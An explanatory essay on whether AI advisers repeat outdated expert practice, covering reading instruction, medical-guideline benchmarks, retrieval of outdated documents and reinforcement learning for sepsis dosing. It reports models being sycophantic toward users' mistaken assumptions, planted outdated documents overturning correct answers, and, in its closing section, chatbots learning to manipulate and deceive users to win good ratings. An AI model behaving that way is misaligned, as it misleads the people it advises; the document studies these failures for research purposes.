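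Much of the pressure came from outside the classroom. Mississippi began rewriting its reading policy in 2013 and its scores rose, though it changed too many things at once to credit phonics alone. Hanford's radio documentaries, which began in 2018, brought the research to parents and politicians. Education Week's regularly updated tracker, *Which States Have Passed 'Science of Reading' Laws?* (Schwartz, 2022), lists 43 states and the District of Columbia as having laws or policies on evidence-based reading instruction as of August 2026. According to the Bush Center's *Monthly Education Update* (2026), 20 states prohibit cueing. Missouri's milder 2025 law lets teachers use it to supplement instruction that is mostly phonics.

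In September 2026 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would give the "science of reading" priority in some federal literacy grants (Schwartz, 2026, *Federal 'Science of Reading' Legislation Passes the House*). Some people who accept the research dislike such laws. Teachers' unions say bans interfere with professional judgment, and the literacy researcher Timothy Shanahan, who served on the National Reading Panel, called the federal effort too sloppy to work.

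### Which experts should a developer copy?

An AI imitating American primary teachers in 2019 would probably have told the parent of a child stuck on a word to point to the picture and ask what word would make sense. An AI imitating reading researchers would have told the parent to cover the picture and help the child sound the word out. It would also have been less likely to recommend matching lessons to a pupil's "learning style", another idea popular among teachers. A developer with no data on how pupils fare would have to choose which of the two to build.

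If Hanford had counted experts, she would have accepted the view of the teachers, who far outnumber the researchers. An AI trained on whatever text was available would have learned the same view. Hanford easily found cueing lessons and posters on Google, Pinterest and a site where teachers sell materials, while many of the papers against cueing are technical and behind paywalls.

A first-grade teacher has also watched hundreds of children learn to read, which most of the psychologists have not. But her experience is a poor test of guessing from context, because the pictures in her students' books give away the words, and by the time the books get hard, the children are in someone else's class.

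Credentials wouldn't have helped the developer much either, because Goodman and Clay were both professors, and most of the professors who trained teachers preferred balanced literacy. They would have had to trust psychology departments over education departments on a question about education, which is hard to justify without already knowing who was right.

A better sign is how each group treated evidence against its own views. Stanovich expected Goodman to be right, ran an experiment that could prove him wrong, and published the result when it did. A developer could have noticed this in the 1980s without following up any pupils. But the same sign would have favored Reading Recovery in 2016, when the program had just submitted to a randomized trial larger than almost any its critics could cite. To choose correctly that year, the developer would have had to ask how long the trial had lasted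 and take seriously the critics' prediction that the gains would vanish, which only later scores could test.

She could also have been misled by people who merely invoke research. Direct Instruction is a family of reading programs with more research behind it than almost anything else on the market, but only four states recommend it as a main resource for teaching reading, according to *Your state probably hasn't approved any Direct Instruction programs. Why not?* (Peak, 2026). Direct Instruction's publisher blames the new reading laws. If the publisher is right, some states are choosing programs because they resemble an official description of good teaching, even when a program with better results is available. *Research Contradicts "Science of Reading" Media Story Being Sold* (Thomas, 2026) quotes a review which found that LETRS, the most common training course for teachers in the new approach,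 misinterprets and omits some of the research it cites. A model trained on that course would copy those mistakes.

Researchers can be right about word recognition and still be wrong about other parts of a reading lesson. The evidence on comprehension is more mixed, with some studies favoring lessons that build general knowledge and others favoring lessons in strategies such as summarizing. There is also little evidence on how other tutoring programs, including those based on phonics, affect children years later, as the Reading Recovery Council of North America fairly points out in its own defense in *Response To Long-Term Impacts of Reading Recovery Through Third and Fourth Grade*. A developer who built a tutor by copying the researchers would have been relying on experiments for how to teach children to read words, but mostly on the researchers' judgment for which program would still be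 helping them in fourth grade.

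## What language models say about superseded practice

Today's chatbots have learned from text by both the teachers who favored guessing and the researchers who opposed it. Nobody can predict from this mixture whether a chatbot will recommend a discredited practice, so researchers have tested chatbots directly. Leading models usually give current answers about practices that medicine abandoned years ago. They do worse on recent changes and often go along with a discredited idea when a user assumes it is true.

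### Medical questions whose answers changed

*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tested eight language models on medical questions for which the verdict of Cochrane reviews had changed. These reviews gather the trials on a question, and Cochrane updates many of them as new trials appear. Between 2000 and early 2024, it reviewed 1,535 questions more than once and changed its verdict on 512. In 2011, for instance, the reviewers could not tell whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but in 2019 they concluded that the drugs may help a little. For each of the 512 questions, the models had to answer, without documents to consult, whether the evidence supported the treatment, refuted it or was insufficient.

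The last two columns below show how well the answers matched the old and new verdicts. They give F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both wrong and missed verdicts.

| Model | Gave the outdated verdict | Match with old verdicts | Match with newest verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.6% | 33.9 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4o | 39.4% | 34.1 | 31.1 |
| Mistral 24B | 38.7% | 33.9 | 33.7 |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 37.3% | 35.9 | 33.1 |
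| BioMistral 7B | 37.1% | 36.3 | 35.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.4% | 30.8 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.2% | 26.7 | 34.1 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 32.0% | 29.3 | 33.2 |

The results do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that all the models consistently relied on outdated knowledge. Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 matched the newest verdicts better than the old ones. A model guessing at random among three verdicts would pick the outdated one a third of the time, give or take about four percentage points over 512 questions. Five of the eight models are within that range.

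DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Mistral are above it, but caution could explain their results. "Not enough information" was the old verdict on 237 questions and the newest verdict on 160. A model that gave this answer every time would match the old verdict on 46% of the questions and the newest on 31%, even if it had memorized no reviews. These figures also show that many of the changes were not medical reversals. Most often, reviewers who had lacked evidence reached a definite verdict for the first time.

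Vladika and colleagues suggest that models learn older findings more deeply because those findings have had longer to spread. OLMo 2 is the only one of the eight models whose training text is fully public, and the titles of older Cochrane reviews appear in it more often than those of newer ones. But OLMo 2 was one of the two models that did better on the newest verdicts, so the explanation is plausible at best.

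*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence that models retain some outdated practice. Its test has 721 multiple-choice questions, each based on a difference between two versions of a clinical guideline. The options are the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15%. It chose one of the two plausible wrong answers only 3% of the time, so most of its mistakes can't have been guesses. Across the 14 models tested, the share of outdated answers ranged from 8% to 27%.

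Models do not simply favor older text, however. When Guan and colleagues asked what the older guideline had recommended, the models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on the current one. Accuracy also declined gradually as guidelines got newer, with no sudden drop at the date when a model's training text ended.

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) reports the test closest to the cases in the earlier sections. It uses recommendations that official sources had withdrawn or narrowed. One was to give beta blockers routinely after a heart attack to patients whose hearts still pump well. Beta blockers had saved lives in the trials of the 1980s. Twelve models answered questions on 33 medical reversals that were years old when the models came out, and on 87 recent ones.

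| Model | Correct on long-settled reversals | Correct on recent reversals |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 64% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 97% | 61% |

The six models not shown scored between 88% and 100% on the old reversals and between 68% and 81% on the recent ones. The recent questions may have been harder, but we would also expect this gap if models learn about a reversal from the articles, guidelines and textbooks that follow it, which take years to accumulate.

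A result in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) is harder to reconcile with the others. The study used an older set of cancer questions. Its answers on one kind of lung cancer were largely out of date, while the guideline behind its liver cancer answers had not changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 85% of the outdated lung cancer answers and GPT-5.4 matched 82%, nearly as high as their rates for the valid liver cancer answers (91% and 89%). Claude Opus 4.6 matched 51% of the outdated answers and 74% of the valid ones.

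Some of the lung cancer answers were presumably still correct, and questions written under an old guideline may not offer the new treatment as an option, so the high figures are weak evidence that these models would recommend outdated care to a patient. After Huang and colleagues trained a small model on current cancer guidelines, its agreement with the outdated lung cancer answers fell from 33% to 23%, and its agreement with the valid liver cancer answers rose from 63% to 82%. Once a corrected guideline exists, developers can teach it to a model without following up any patients.

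### Models that had the new guideline in front of them

A developer could instead give the model the new guideline each time it answers. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested how well this works using ChronoEvo, a benchmark of 1,709 changes to individual recommendations. They gave 14 models the old recommendation and the relevant evidence from the updated guideline, then asked for the recommendation that now applied. Another model, GPT-5, judged whether each answer recognized the change, was clinically correct and included everything that had changed.

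| Model | Recognized the change | Clinically correct | Applied the change in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

The gap between the first and last columns is large for every model, but most of it doesn't come from repeating the old practice. Zeng and colleagues examined the errors of Qwen3 4B and found outdated content in only 5.9% of its answers. More often, the model left something out, such as an important qualification, or misstated how strong or certain the recommendation was. Instructing the model to put the new evidence first cut the outdated content to 4.3% and raised clinical correctness from 80.2% to 82.6%, but did not measurably increase the share of changes it applied in full.

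Two clinicians checked 300 of the answers and judged that 144 did not fully apply the change. They considered 61 of those clinically wrong and the other 83 incomplete but acceptable. GPT-5's grades were slightly higher than the clinicians', so the table's figures for complete answers may be a little too high.

Few of the 1,709 changes resemble a medical reversal. The largest group is 541 new recommendations, and only 75 changes remove an old one. Qwen3 4B applied 72% of the removals in full, its best result for any kind of change. It did worst on replacements, where it had to drop one practice and describe another, and applied only 41% of those in full. Dropping a recommendation when told to may therefore be easier for a model than explaining what to do instead.

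### Myths that people believe more often than models do

In one comparison, language models accepted fewer popular misconceptions than people did, which would not be expected if they simply repeated what most people write. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, tested models on 50 statements from a 2009 book that debunks popular psychology, such as the claim that handwriting reveals personality. People in earlier research had accepted more than half of the statements. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 rated 8% of them as true, Llama 3.3 22% and GPT-4o 24%.

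The models generally accepted more myths when the user began with "I truly believe", and fewer when the user sounded skeptical. Koopman and Zuccon also had models write a short passage defending each myth, then supplied it as background for the question. With that passage, Llama 3.3 accepted 65% of the myths, Gemini 51% and GPT-4o 41%. Only Llama 4 was unaffected, at 4%. With a passage against each myth, the figure fell to zero for three of the models and to 8% for GPT-4o. The models had evidently learned both sides, and the text in the prompt could determine which one they repeated.

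In education the same weakness appears without any planted text. Richter, Spitzer and colleagues, in *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior*, tested free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek in early 2025 on 20 false beliefs about the brain and learning. One was that pupils learn better when lessons match their learning style, which 93% of British teachers in an earlier survey had accepted. The researchers presented each myth in four ways, 14 times per model:

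| How the myth appeared | Models' error rate |
|---|---|
| As a statement to judge true or false | 26–27% |
| Inside a practical request, such as one for ideas for "my visual learners" | 51–66% |
| The same request, with an instruction to rely on scientific evidence | slightly lower |
| The same request, with a further instruction to correct unsupported assumptions | 14–24% |

When asked directly, the language models judged statements about educational neuromyths more accurately than educators, who typically get 40% to 60% of them wrong. But the models usually didn't warn a teacher who already assumed a myth was true, even though they could often have identified it. *Can ChatGPT Catch Educational Neuromyths?* (Moeller and Spitzer, 2025), a summary by two of the researchers, describes ChatGPT suggesting activities for visual learners as if the category mattered. The researchers call this sycophancy,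 a tendency to agree with the user. Developers who train models on users' approval may be encouraging it, though this study did not test the cause.

For an AI adviser, practical requests matter more than direct questions. A parent in 2019 whose child's teacher had told her to encourage guessing words from context is unlikely to have asked whether guessing works. She would have asked for books with helpful pictures, and a model that knew all the research on reading could still have recommended them. The last row of the table suggests that this problem is fairly easy to correct, since adding a single instruction brought errors below the rate for direct questions. But teachers who believe a myth have little reason to add that instruction, so the developer would have to build it in.

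Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel (2026), in *When Machines Get It Wrong*, found the opposite of the psychology result. They gave true and false statements about autism to 178 people in Spain and to GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. They report an error rate of 36.2% for the people and 44.8% for the models, and suggest that knowing an autistic person teaches things that text does not.

Their published figures don't support the comparison. On average, 22% of people agreed with each false statement and 28% failed to agree with each true one, and no average of the two can reach 36%. People's average agreement with all the statements, true and false, was 37%. If the researchers used something like that as the error rate, a model could have scored worse than people by agreeing with more of the true statements. The paper doesn't give the models' results on individual statements, so readers can't check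 whether this happened. The paper is weak evidence against the other two studies.

### Searching the literature just after a reversal

Many medical chatbots search for articles before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The program converts the question and every article into lists of numbers, arranged so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. It then scores each article by cosine similarity,

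cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| · |d|)

where q is the list for the question and d the list for the article, and passes the highest-scoring articles to the language model. The score measures whether an article is on the right subject. It does not depend on how good the study was or on whether a later one contradicted it.

Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic* points out that in the years after the COURAGE trial of 2007, a search for evidence on stable angina would have turned up more papers in favor of stenting than against it. Suppose that 100 articles match a question equally well, that ten of them report the new finding, and that the program picks five at random. In 58% of searches, none of the five would mention the new finding, and in fewer than 1% would most of them report it. A model that followed the majority would nearly always recommend the old practice, although a better one might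 give a single large trial more weight than four smaller studies.

The article also overstates a result from *Contradictions in Context* (Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues, 2025), which it cites as showing that contradictory documents lower accuracy by up to 20%. Javadi and colleagues asked five models about 1,476 medicines and gave them abstracts that closely matched the question, strongly contradicted one another, or barely contradicted one another. The 20% is the drop in how many words one model's answers shared with official leaflets, which is a poor measure of accuracy. The average drop across the five models in the paper's own table is about 12%, and roughly three-quarters of that drop also occurred with the least contradictory abstracts. Most of the drop therefore seems to have come from abstracts that fitted the question less well.

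Ahmed and colleagues give stronger evidence that outdated documents mislead models. They took questions that a model had answered correctly from memory and added one line stating the old recommendation and its year. When the prompt didn't tell the models to trust this line, it overturned 30% of a small Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a small Qwen model's. When the prompt said to follow the document wherever it conflicted with prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. In a separate trial, one outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers from GPT-5.5, a much stronger model.

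The higher rates are partly due to the models being told to follow the document. But developers often give medical chatbots a similar instruction to rely on the retrieved text, because this makes them less likely to invent facts. The instruction is useful when the text is current. In the same study, six models given an up-to-date document corrected 97% to 100% of their earlier mistakes.

### What search tools can do about it

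The simplest remedy is to favor newer articles:

score = α · similarity + (1 − α) · recency

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much similarity counts. Ahmed and colleagues tested a ranking of this kind on sets of one current and two outdated documents. It reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate, and did little when they were missing.

A newer article can still be wrong. Observational studies continued to find fewer heart attacks among women on hormones long after the 2002 trial, and a search that favored recent work would have ranked those studies above the trial. *Behind the Magic* therefore proposes weighing a study's design, size and source as well as its date. This would have helped with hormones and stents, where large randomized trials existed, but not with infant sleeping position, where researchers could not ethically run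 such a trial.

Models are much more likely to drop an obsolete recommendation when told directly that it has lapsed than when given only dates. Ahmed and colleagues tested 50 old recommendations, changing only the date on which the model was supposedly answering, so that each recommendation was valid on one date and obsolete on the other. With dates alone, a large Qwen model switched to the new answer in 6 of the 50 cases and a large Llama model in 7. When the prompt also stated when the old advice had stopped applying, Qwen switched in all 50 and Llama in at least 47.

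Search tools could supply such notices by tracking which document replaced which. Text similarity alone can't show this, because an amended policy and its predecessor may differ in a single number. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes VersionRAG, a system that records the versions of each document. It answered 90% of questions about changing documents correctly, compared with 58% for an ordinary search. Those documents were not medical, and a journal article has no official successor. When a trial contradicts thirty earlier papers, the papers stay in the database unmarked until someone writes a review or guideline that points out the contradiction.

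OpenEvidence, a search tool for doctors, may already do some of this. A reader of *Behind the Magic* asked it to respond to the article, and its response described a system that prioritizes guidelines, strong study designs and recent work, and points out disagreements, though a chatbot's description of itself is poor evidence of how it works. Prioritizing guidelines would have helped with stents, since the 2007 guidelines already advised starting with drugs. But if a guideline recommends a mistaken practice, a tool that follows this rule would keep recommending it until a committee revised the guideline.

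General search tools have had mixed results so far. Guan and colleagues connected GPT-5 to two of them, and its accuracy on current recommendations rose by 5.6 points with one and fell by 3.2 with the other. In one failure they examined, the tool found the correct guideline, but the model also read other web pages and answered wrongly.

### Errors that nobody has exposed yet

Like *TruthfulQA*, all these tests need an answer key, so they cover only errors that somebody has already exposed in print. A model that scores 100% on long-settled reversals has learned the corrections, but it might have recommended every one of those practices if its training data had predated the trials.

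The recent reversals in Ahmed and colleagues' test come close to avoiding this problem, since some happened after the models were trained. But the results combine these with reversals from shortly before training. The training data could also have included the trial that prompted a change, published years before the official guidance changed. Scores of 61% to 90% therefore don't show that any model anticipated a reversal.

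Recognizing that a practice rests on weak evidence would be a more basic ability. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) asked 22 openly available models to grade the evidence behind clinical claims on a four-level scale, and their grades were no better than chance. A simple statistical formula applied to the models' internal activity did better, scoring about 72 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. But much of that signal came from the wording of the claims, and it did not carry over between grading systems.

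That is discouraging for the idea that an AI could have avoided the heart-drug error by grading the evidence, but the test was hard. The models saw each claim without the studies behind it, and none of the models was among the strongest available. An automatic ranking of trial reports supplied nearly all the grades treated as correct. The collection includes 395 medical reversals, but it labels them as having strong evidence, as they appeared to before the reversal, so a model that rightly doubted one would have lost marks.

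A fairer test would use a model whose training data predates the correction. Telling a current model to answer as if it were 1988 is not enough. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge. Models are also bad at dating the information they have learned. When Guan and colleagues asked about the same recommendations for every year from 2000 to 2026, GPT-5 switched from the old recommendation to the new one in the right year in only 4% of cases.

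Researchers have begun to train models on old text alone. Talkie, one of the largest, learned from 260 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of English published before 1930. Its makers scanned the books with older software, because modern tools that use language models can slip present-day facts into the text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks by measuring how much probability models assign to descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. If nothing has leaked, events after the cutoff date should be noticeably less probable than earlier ones. No published study appears to have asked a model of this kind about medical practices that trials later overturned.

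The experiment would not be complicated. Researchers would train a model on text up to a cutoff date and ask it about practices that were standard at the time, some of which later trials overturned and some of which they confirmed. *A decade of reversal* offers a ready-made list of both kinds, drawn from studies published from 2001 to 2010, so the training text could end in 2000. For each practice, the model would estimate the probability that a good trial would find a benefit. The result would be

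D = (average probability for confirmed practices) − (average probability for overturned practices)

A model that copied the confidence of the doctors of its day might answer 90% every time, which gives a D of zero. A uniformly skeptical model that answered 20% every time would also get zero. D would be well above zero only if the model could use work published by 2000 to tell the two groups apart. Researchers could then ask the same model what it would prescribe, to see whether the doubt in its answers affected its advice.

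Existing models are not suitable. Talkie was trained on text from before 1930, which contains hardly any randomized trials and so almost none of the evidence that might have raised doubts in 1988 or 2000. Most later text is still under copyright. Developers also train chatbots on conversations and ratings from people living now, who could unintentionally pass on what they know about hormones or stents.

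Researchers could avoid both problems by asking today's strongest models to predict the results of ongoing trials of established practices, publishing the predictions, and waiting for the trials to finish. No later knowledge could leak into the predictions, but collecting enough trials to learn much from D would take years.

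## Systems trained on outcomes

A chatbot trained on text can repeat a correction only after somebody has written it down. A program that learns from results doesn't have to wait, and in the board game Go such a program overtook one that had started by copying people. Learning from results is harder in medicine because nobody can return a patient to the same starting point and try a different treatment. It is also harder for chatbots, since they can change the person who reports the result.

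### What a perfect simulator makes possible

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, then improved by playing against itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and random moves. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, learning from who won, and then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to imitate human games. That network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but it played worse.

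A computer programmed with the rules of Go can simulate the game perfectly. It can try a move, play on to a definite result, then return to the same position and try another, without harming anyone. Doctors can't do this with a patient. No comparable rules describe how a sick body will respond to a drug, so a medical program has to learn from experiments on patients or from records of what doctors did.

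### Learning sepsis treatment from records

Sepsis is an infection so severe that organs begin to fail. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels), but the doses they give vary widely. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning to look for better doses in the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital.

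The researchers divided up to 72 hours of each patient's records into four-hour steps and sorted the steps into 750 states according to 48 measurements, such as age, blood pressure and urine output. Each action combined one of five fluid doses with one of five vasopressor doses, giving 25 possible actions. The reward came only at the end and was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

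The researchers then counted how often patients moved from each state to each other state after each action. These counts gave a table of probabilities, T(s′ | s, a), that served as a rough simulator. The program, called the AI Clinician, used it to find the action in each state with the highest value of

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · [R(s′) + γ · V(s′)]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, R(s′) is the reward on reaching one, and V(s′) is the value of the best treatment from there on. The researchers set γ to 0.99, so a death days later counted almost as much as an immediate one. This is close to the opposite of myopic training.

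Komorowski and colleagues tested the resulting policy on records of 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. On average it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. On the scale from −100 to 100, they estimated the value of the doctors' treatment at 56.9 and the AI's at 84.5. Death rates were lowest among patients whose actual doses were closest to the recommended ones.

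Those scores imply a very large benefit. If we ignore γ, a score of V corresponds to a death rate of (100 − V)/200, or about 22% for the doctors and 8% for the AI. Allowing for γ lowers both rates. According to the same paper, all attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had failed. It would be surprising if adjusting the doses of two old treatments prevented most of the deaths.

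The low death rate among patients whose doses matched the recommendations isn't strong evidence either. A patient who needs a huge dose of vasopressor is more likely to die whatever the doctor does, and that dose will be far from any moderate recommendation.

### Scoring a new policy on old records

Nobody had treated patients according to the AI's policy, so the researchers had to estimate how it would perform from patients whose doctors had followed their own judgment. The usual method gives extra weight to the cases in which the doctor happened to do what the new policy recommends. Weisenthal derives the formula for a single decision:

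E[U under π] = E[ (π(T | X) / π₀(T | X)) · U ]

Here π is the new policy, π₀ is the doctors' policy, and the average on the right is over the patients in the records. Suppose doctors gave a drug to 200 of 1,000 similar patients, and the new policy would give it to all 1,000. Each of the 200 gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and the other 800 get a weight of zero, so the new policy's score depends only on what happened to the 200 who were treated.

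When treatment involves a series of decisions, the weights multiply:

w = [π(a₁ | s₁) / π₀(a₁ | s₁)] · [π(a₂ | s₂) / π₀(a₂ | s₂)] · …

If the new policy always picks one action, a patient counts only if the doctor picked the same action at every step. Suppose doctors agree with the policy with probability *p* at each step, independently of the other steps. The share of patients who still count after *n* steps is then pⁿ. Patients in the AI Clinician's data had about 14 steps on average, which leaves very few of them:

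| Doctors agree at each step | Patients who count out of 10,000, after 1 step | After 5 steps | After 14 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 9,000 | 5,905 | 2,288 |
| 70% | 7,000 | 1,681 | 68 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 313 | fewer than 1 |

A doctor who agrees with the program at noon will probably still agree at four o'clock, so more patients would match than this. But doctors in the test hospitals came close to the recommended fluid dose only about 36% of the time, and to the recommended vasopressor dose 58%.

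For scoring, Komorowski and colleagues treated the AI as if it chose its recommended action 99% of the time and spread the other 1% over the remaining 24 actions. This keeps every patient in the calculation, but hardly changes which patients determine the score. If doctors choose two actions equally often and the AI recommends one of them, a single decision to use the other cuts a patient's weight by a factor of about 2,400.

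*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* cautions that such estimates can be right on average but vary greatly when the two policies overlap little. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) reports tests of four versions of the method on sepsis records and describes all four as unreliable for this problem.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) made the best-known criticism of the AI Clinician in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They pointed out that under this kind of scoring, a policy of giving no fluids or vasopressors usually scored higher than the doctors' treatment. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the score for that policy uses only patients who received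 neither treatment, and that these are the healthiest patients.

In a hypothetical ward, sixty mildly ill patients get no drugs and three die. Forty severely ill patients get drugs and sixteen die. The death rate under the doctors' treatment is 19%, but the estimated rate if nobody got drugs is 5%, because that estimate uses only the sixty mildly ill patients. Reweighting could correct the estimate only if some severely ill patients had gone without drugs and the records showed how ill each patient was.

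The reply correctly adds that the AI Clinician can't have learned simply to leave patients untreated, since it recommended more vasopressor than the doctors gave. But if the scoring method can rate withholding treatment above ordinary care, a high score for another policy is weak evidence that the policy would save lives. The researchers had also built 500 versions of the program and kept the one that scored best by this method. Testing that version at other hospitals protects against having chosen one that scored well by chance, but not against a bias in the method, which they used for both the selection and the test.

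Komorowski and colleagues also checked their simulator by running it with the doctors' usual doses. It predicted a death rate of 22.47%, and the real rate was 22.5%. This shows that the simulator reproduces what happened under ordinary treatment, but the AI often recommended something different. In 237 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the action the AI recommended at most 5% of the time.

Komorowski and colleagues make a better case for their choice of reward. Jeter and colleagues wanted more attention to keeping blood pressure up from hour to hour. Komorowski and colleagues replied that treatments aimed at blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels can improve those measurements but worsen survival, just as the heart-rhythm drugs reduced extra beats but increased deaths. They described their program as a proof of concept that was far from ready to direct treatment.

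### When to start vasopressin

A later project addressed the narrower question of when to add a second drug, vasopressin, in septic shock. Doctors usually start with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may add vasopressin if blood pressure stays low, but guidelines offer little help with the timing. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a program on data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin or wait. They compared its advice with what doctors had done for 10,217 patients elsewhere in the United States.

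| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who get vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Typical start after the onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Typical norepinephrine dose at that point, in micrograms per kilogram per minute | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The odds of dying in the hospital were 0.81 times as high when a patient's treatment agreed with the rule as when it didn't (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). The overlap problem should be smaller than for the AI Clinician because there are only two actions to choose between, but the rule still differs greatly from practice. Among 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and whose doctors gave it, only 338 received it in the recommended hour.

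The result also lost statistical significance when the researchers used two-hour steps, when they gave each part of the reward equal weight, and when they lowered γ from 0.99 to 0.95. Confounding is another possible explanation. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, note that the study had no data on prompt, suitable antibiotics or on control of the source of infection, either of which could affect both treatment and survival. An unrecorded factor could account for the whole benefit with only a moderate link to both treatment and survival (a risk ratio of about 1.46 for each).

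Murray and colleagues also question the reward, which combined survival with short-term measurements. A death subtracted 20 points, and each reduction in the norepinephrine dose added one. Ignoring the discount factor γ and the other measurements, a patient whose dose fell every hour for 21 hours and who then died would still have a positive score.

Vasopressin lets doctors use less norepinephrine, so a program could earn points by starting it early even if that saved nobody. Randomized trials have found that vasopressin and similar drugs reduce the doses of other vasopressors, but the evidence that they reduce deaths is uncertain (relative risk 0.95, interval 0.87 to 1.04). Still, Kalimouttou and colleagues' rule also did better than the doctors when they scored it on deaths alone, though that comparison again used reweighted records.

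*When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* (Rimawi, 2025) reports that patients who started vasopressin at higher norepinephrine doses died more often, and attributes this to how sick they were by then rather than to the exact timing. Natalie Achamallah, an intensive care physician, told CHEST Physician that the 2025 study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. The study itself calls for randomized trials before any use at the bedside.

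### Trials of the learned policies

As of late 2026, no published randomized trial appears to have tested either learned policy. The closest trial is VASSPR, described in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025). It began in February 2024, before the vasopressin study was published, and compares two fixed rules. Each month, thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho switch between recommending vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose reaches 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute and recommending it when the dose reaches 0.4.

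The planned 2,050 patients would probably be enough to detect a fall in deaths within 28 days from 33.0% to 27.6%, but a smaller benefit could easily go undetected. A copy of the trial's registry entry on BiotechHunter gives July 2026 as the date for completing the main data, and the investigators don't appear to have published results yet. Better results with the lower threshold would support the direction of the learned rule's advice. They wouldn't show that adjusting the start to each patient, which is the reason for using a learned rule, improves on a simple fixed threshold.

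Another trial bears on the AI Clinician's general preference for less fluid and more vasopressor. *To squeeze or not to squeeze. The ARISE-FLUIDS trial*, from St Emlyn's, describes how researchers randomly assigned 1,000 emergency patients in septic shock to restricted fluids with early vasopressors or to more fluids with later vasopressors. A clinician commenting on the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal noted more deaths in the early-vasopressor group, though chance could explain the difference. The trial doesn't refute the AI Clinician, which adjusted doses to each patient and worked from intensive care records. But if less fluid and more vasopressor could prevent most sepsis deaths, one would expect such a trial to show some sign of it.

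### Ratings from people a chatbot can change

A chatbot can persuade a user to give it a good rating, whereas the AI Clinician could not have used persuasion to keep a patient alive. Carroll and colleagues show that it is hard to design a system without this incentive to persuade. They write θ for everything about a person that affects their judgments, such as beliefs, moods and preferences, and R_θ for the scores the person gives in that condition. If θ changes during a series of conversations, the developer has to decide which version of the person does the scoring.

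| Whose scores count | What training maximizes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Sum of R at the current θ | Converting Bob to conspiracy theories pays off from the third step |
| The person at the end | Sum of R at the final θ | Converting Bob pays off from the first step |
| The person at the start | Sum of R at the initial θ | A therapy chatbot encourages unhealthy thinking that the client would have outgrown |
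| Every possible version | Only actions that all versions prefer to inaction, or accept equally | The assistant may have to do nothing |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules, and each either rewards influence that people might object to or can leave the assistant too cautious to be useful. Ordinary training on human ratings is closest to the rule that uses the person's preferences at the end, because people judge a reply after it has affected them.

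Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a language model learns from such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to be safe, and had other language models play its users. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the Llama model toward replies that got a thumbs-up and away from replies that got a thumbs-down.

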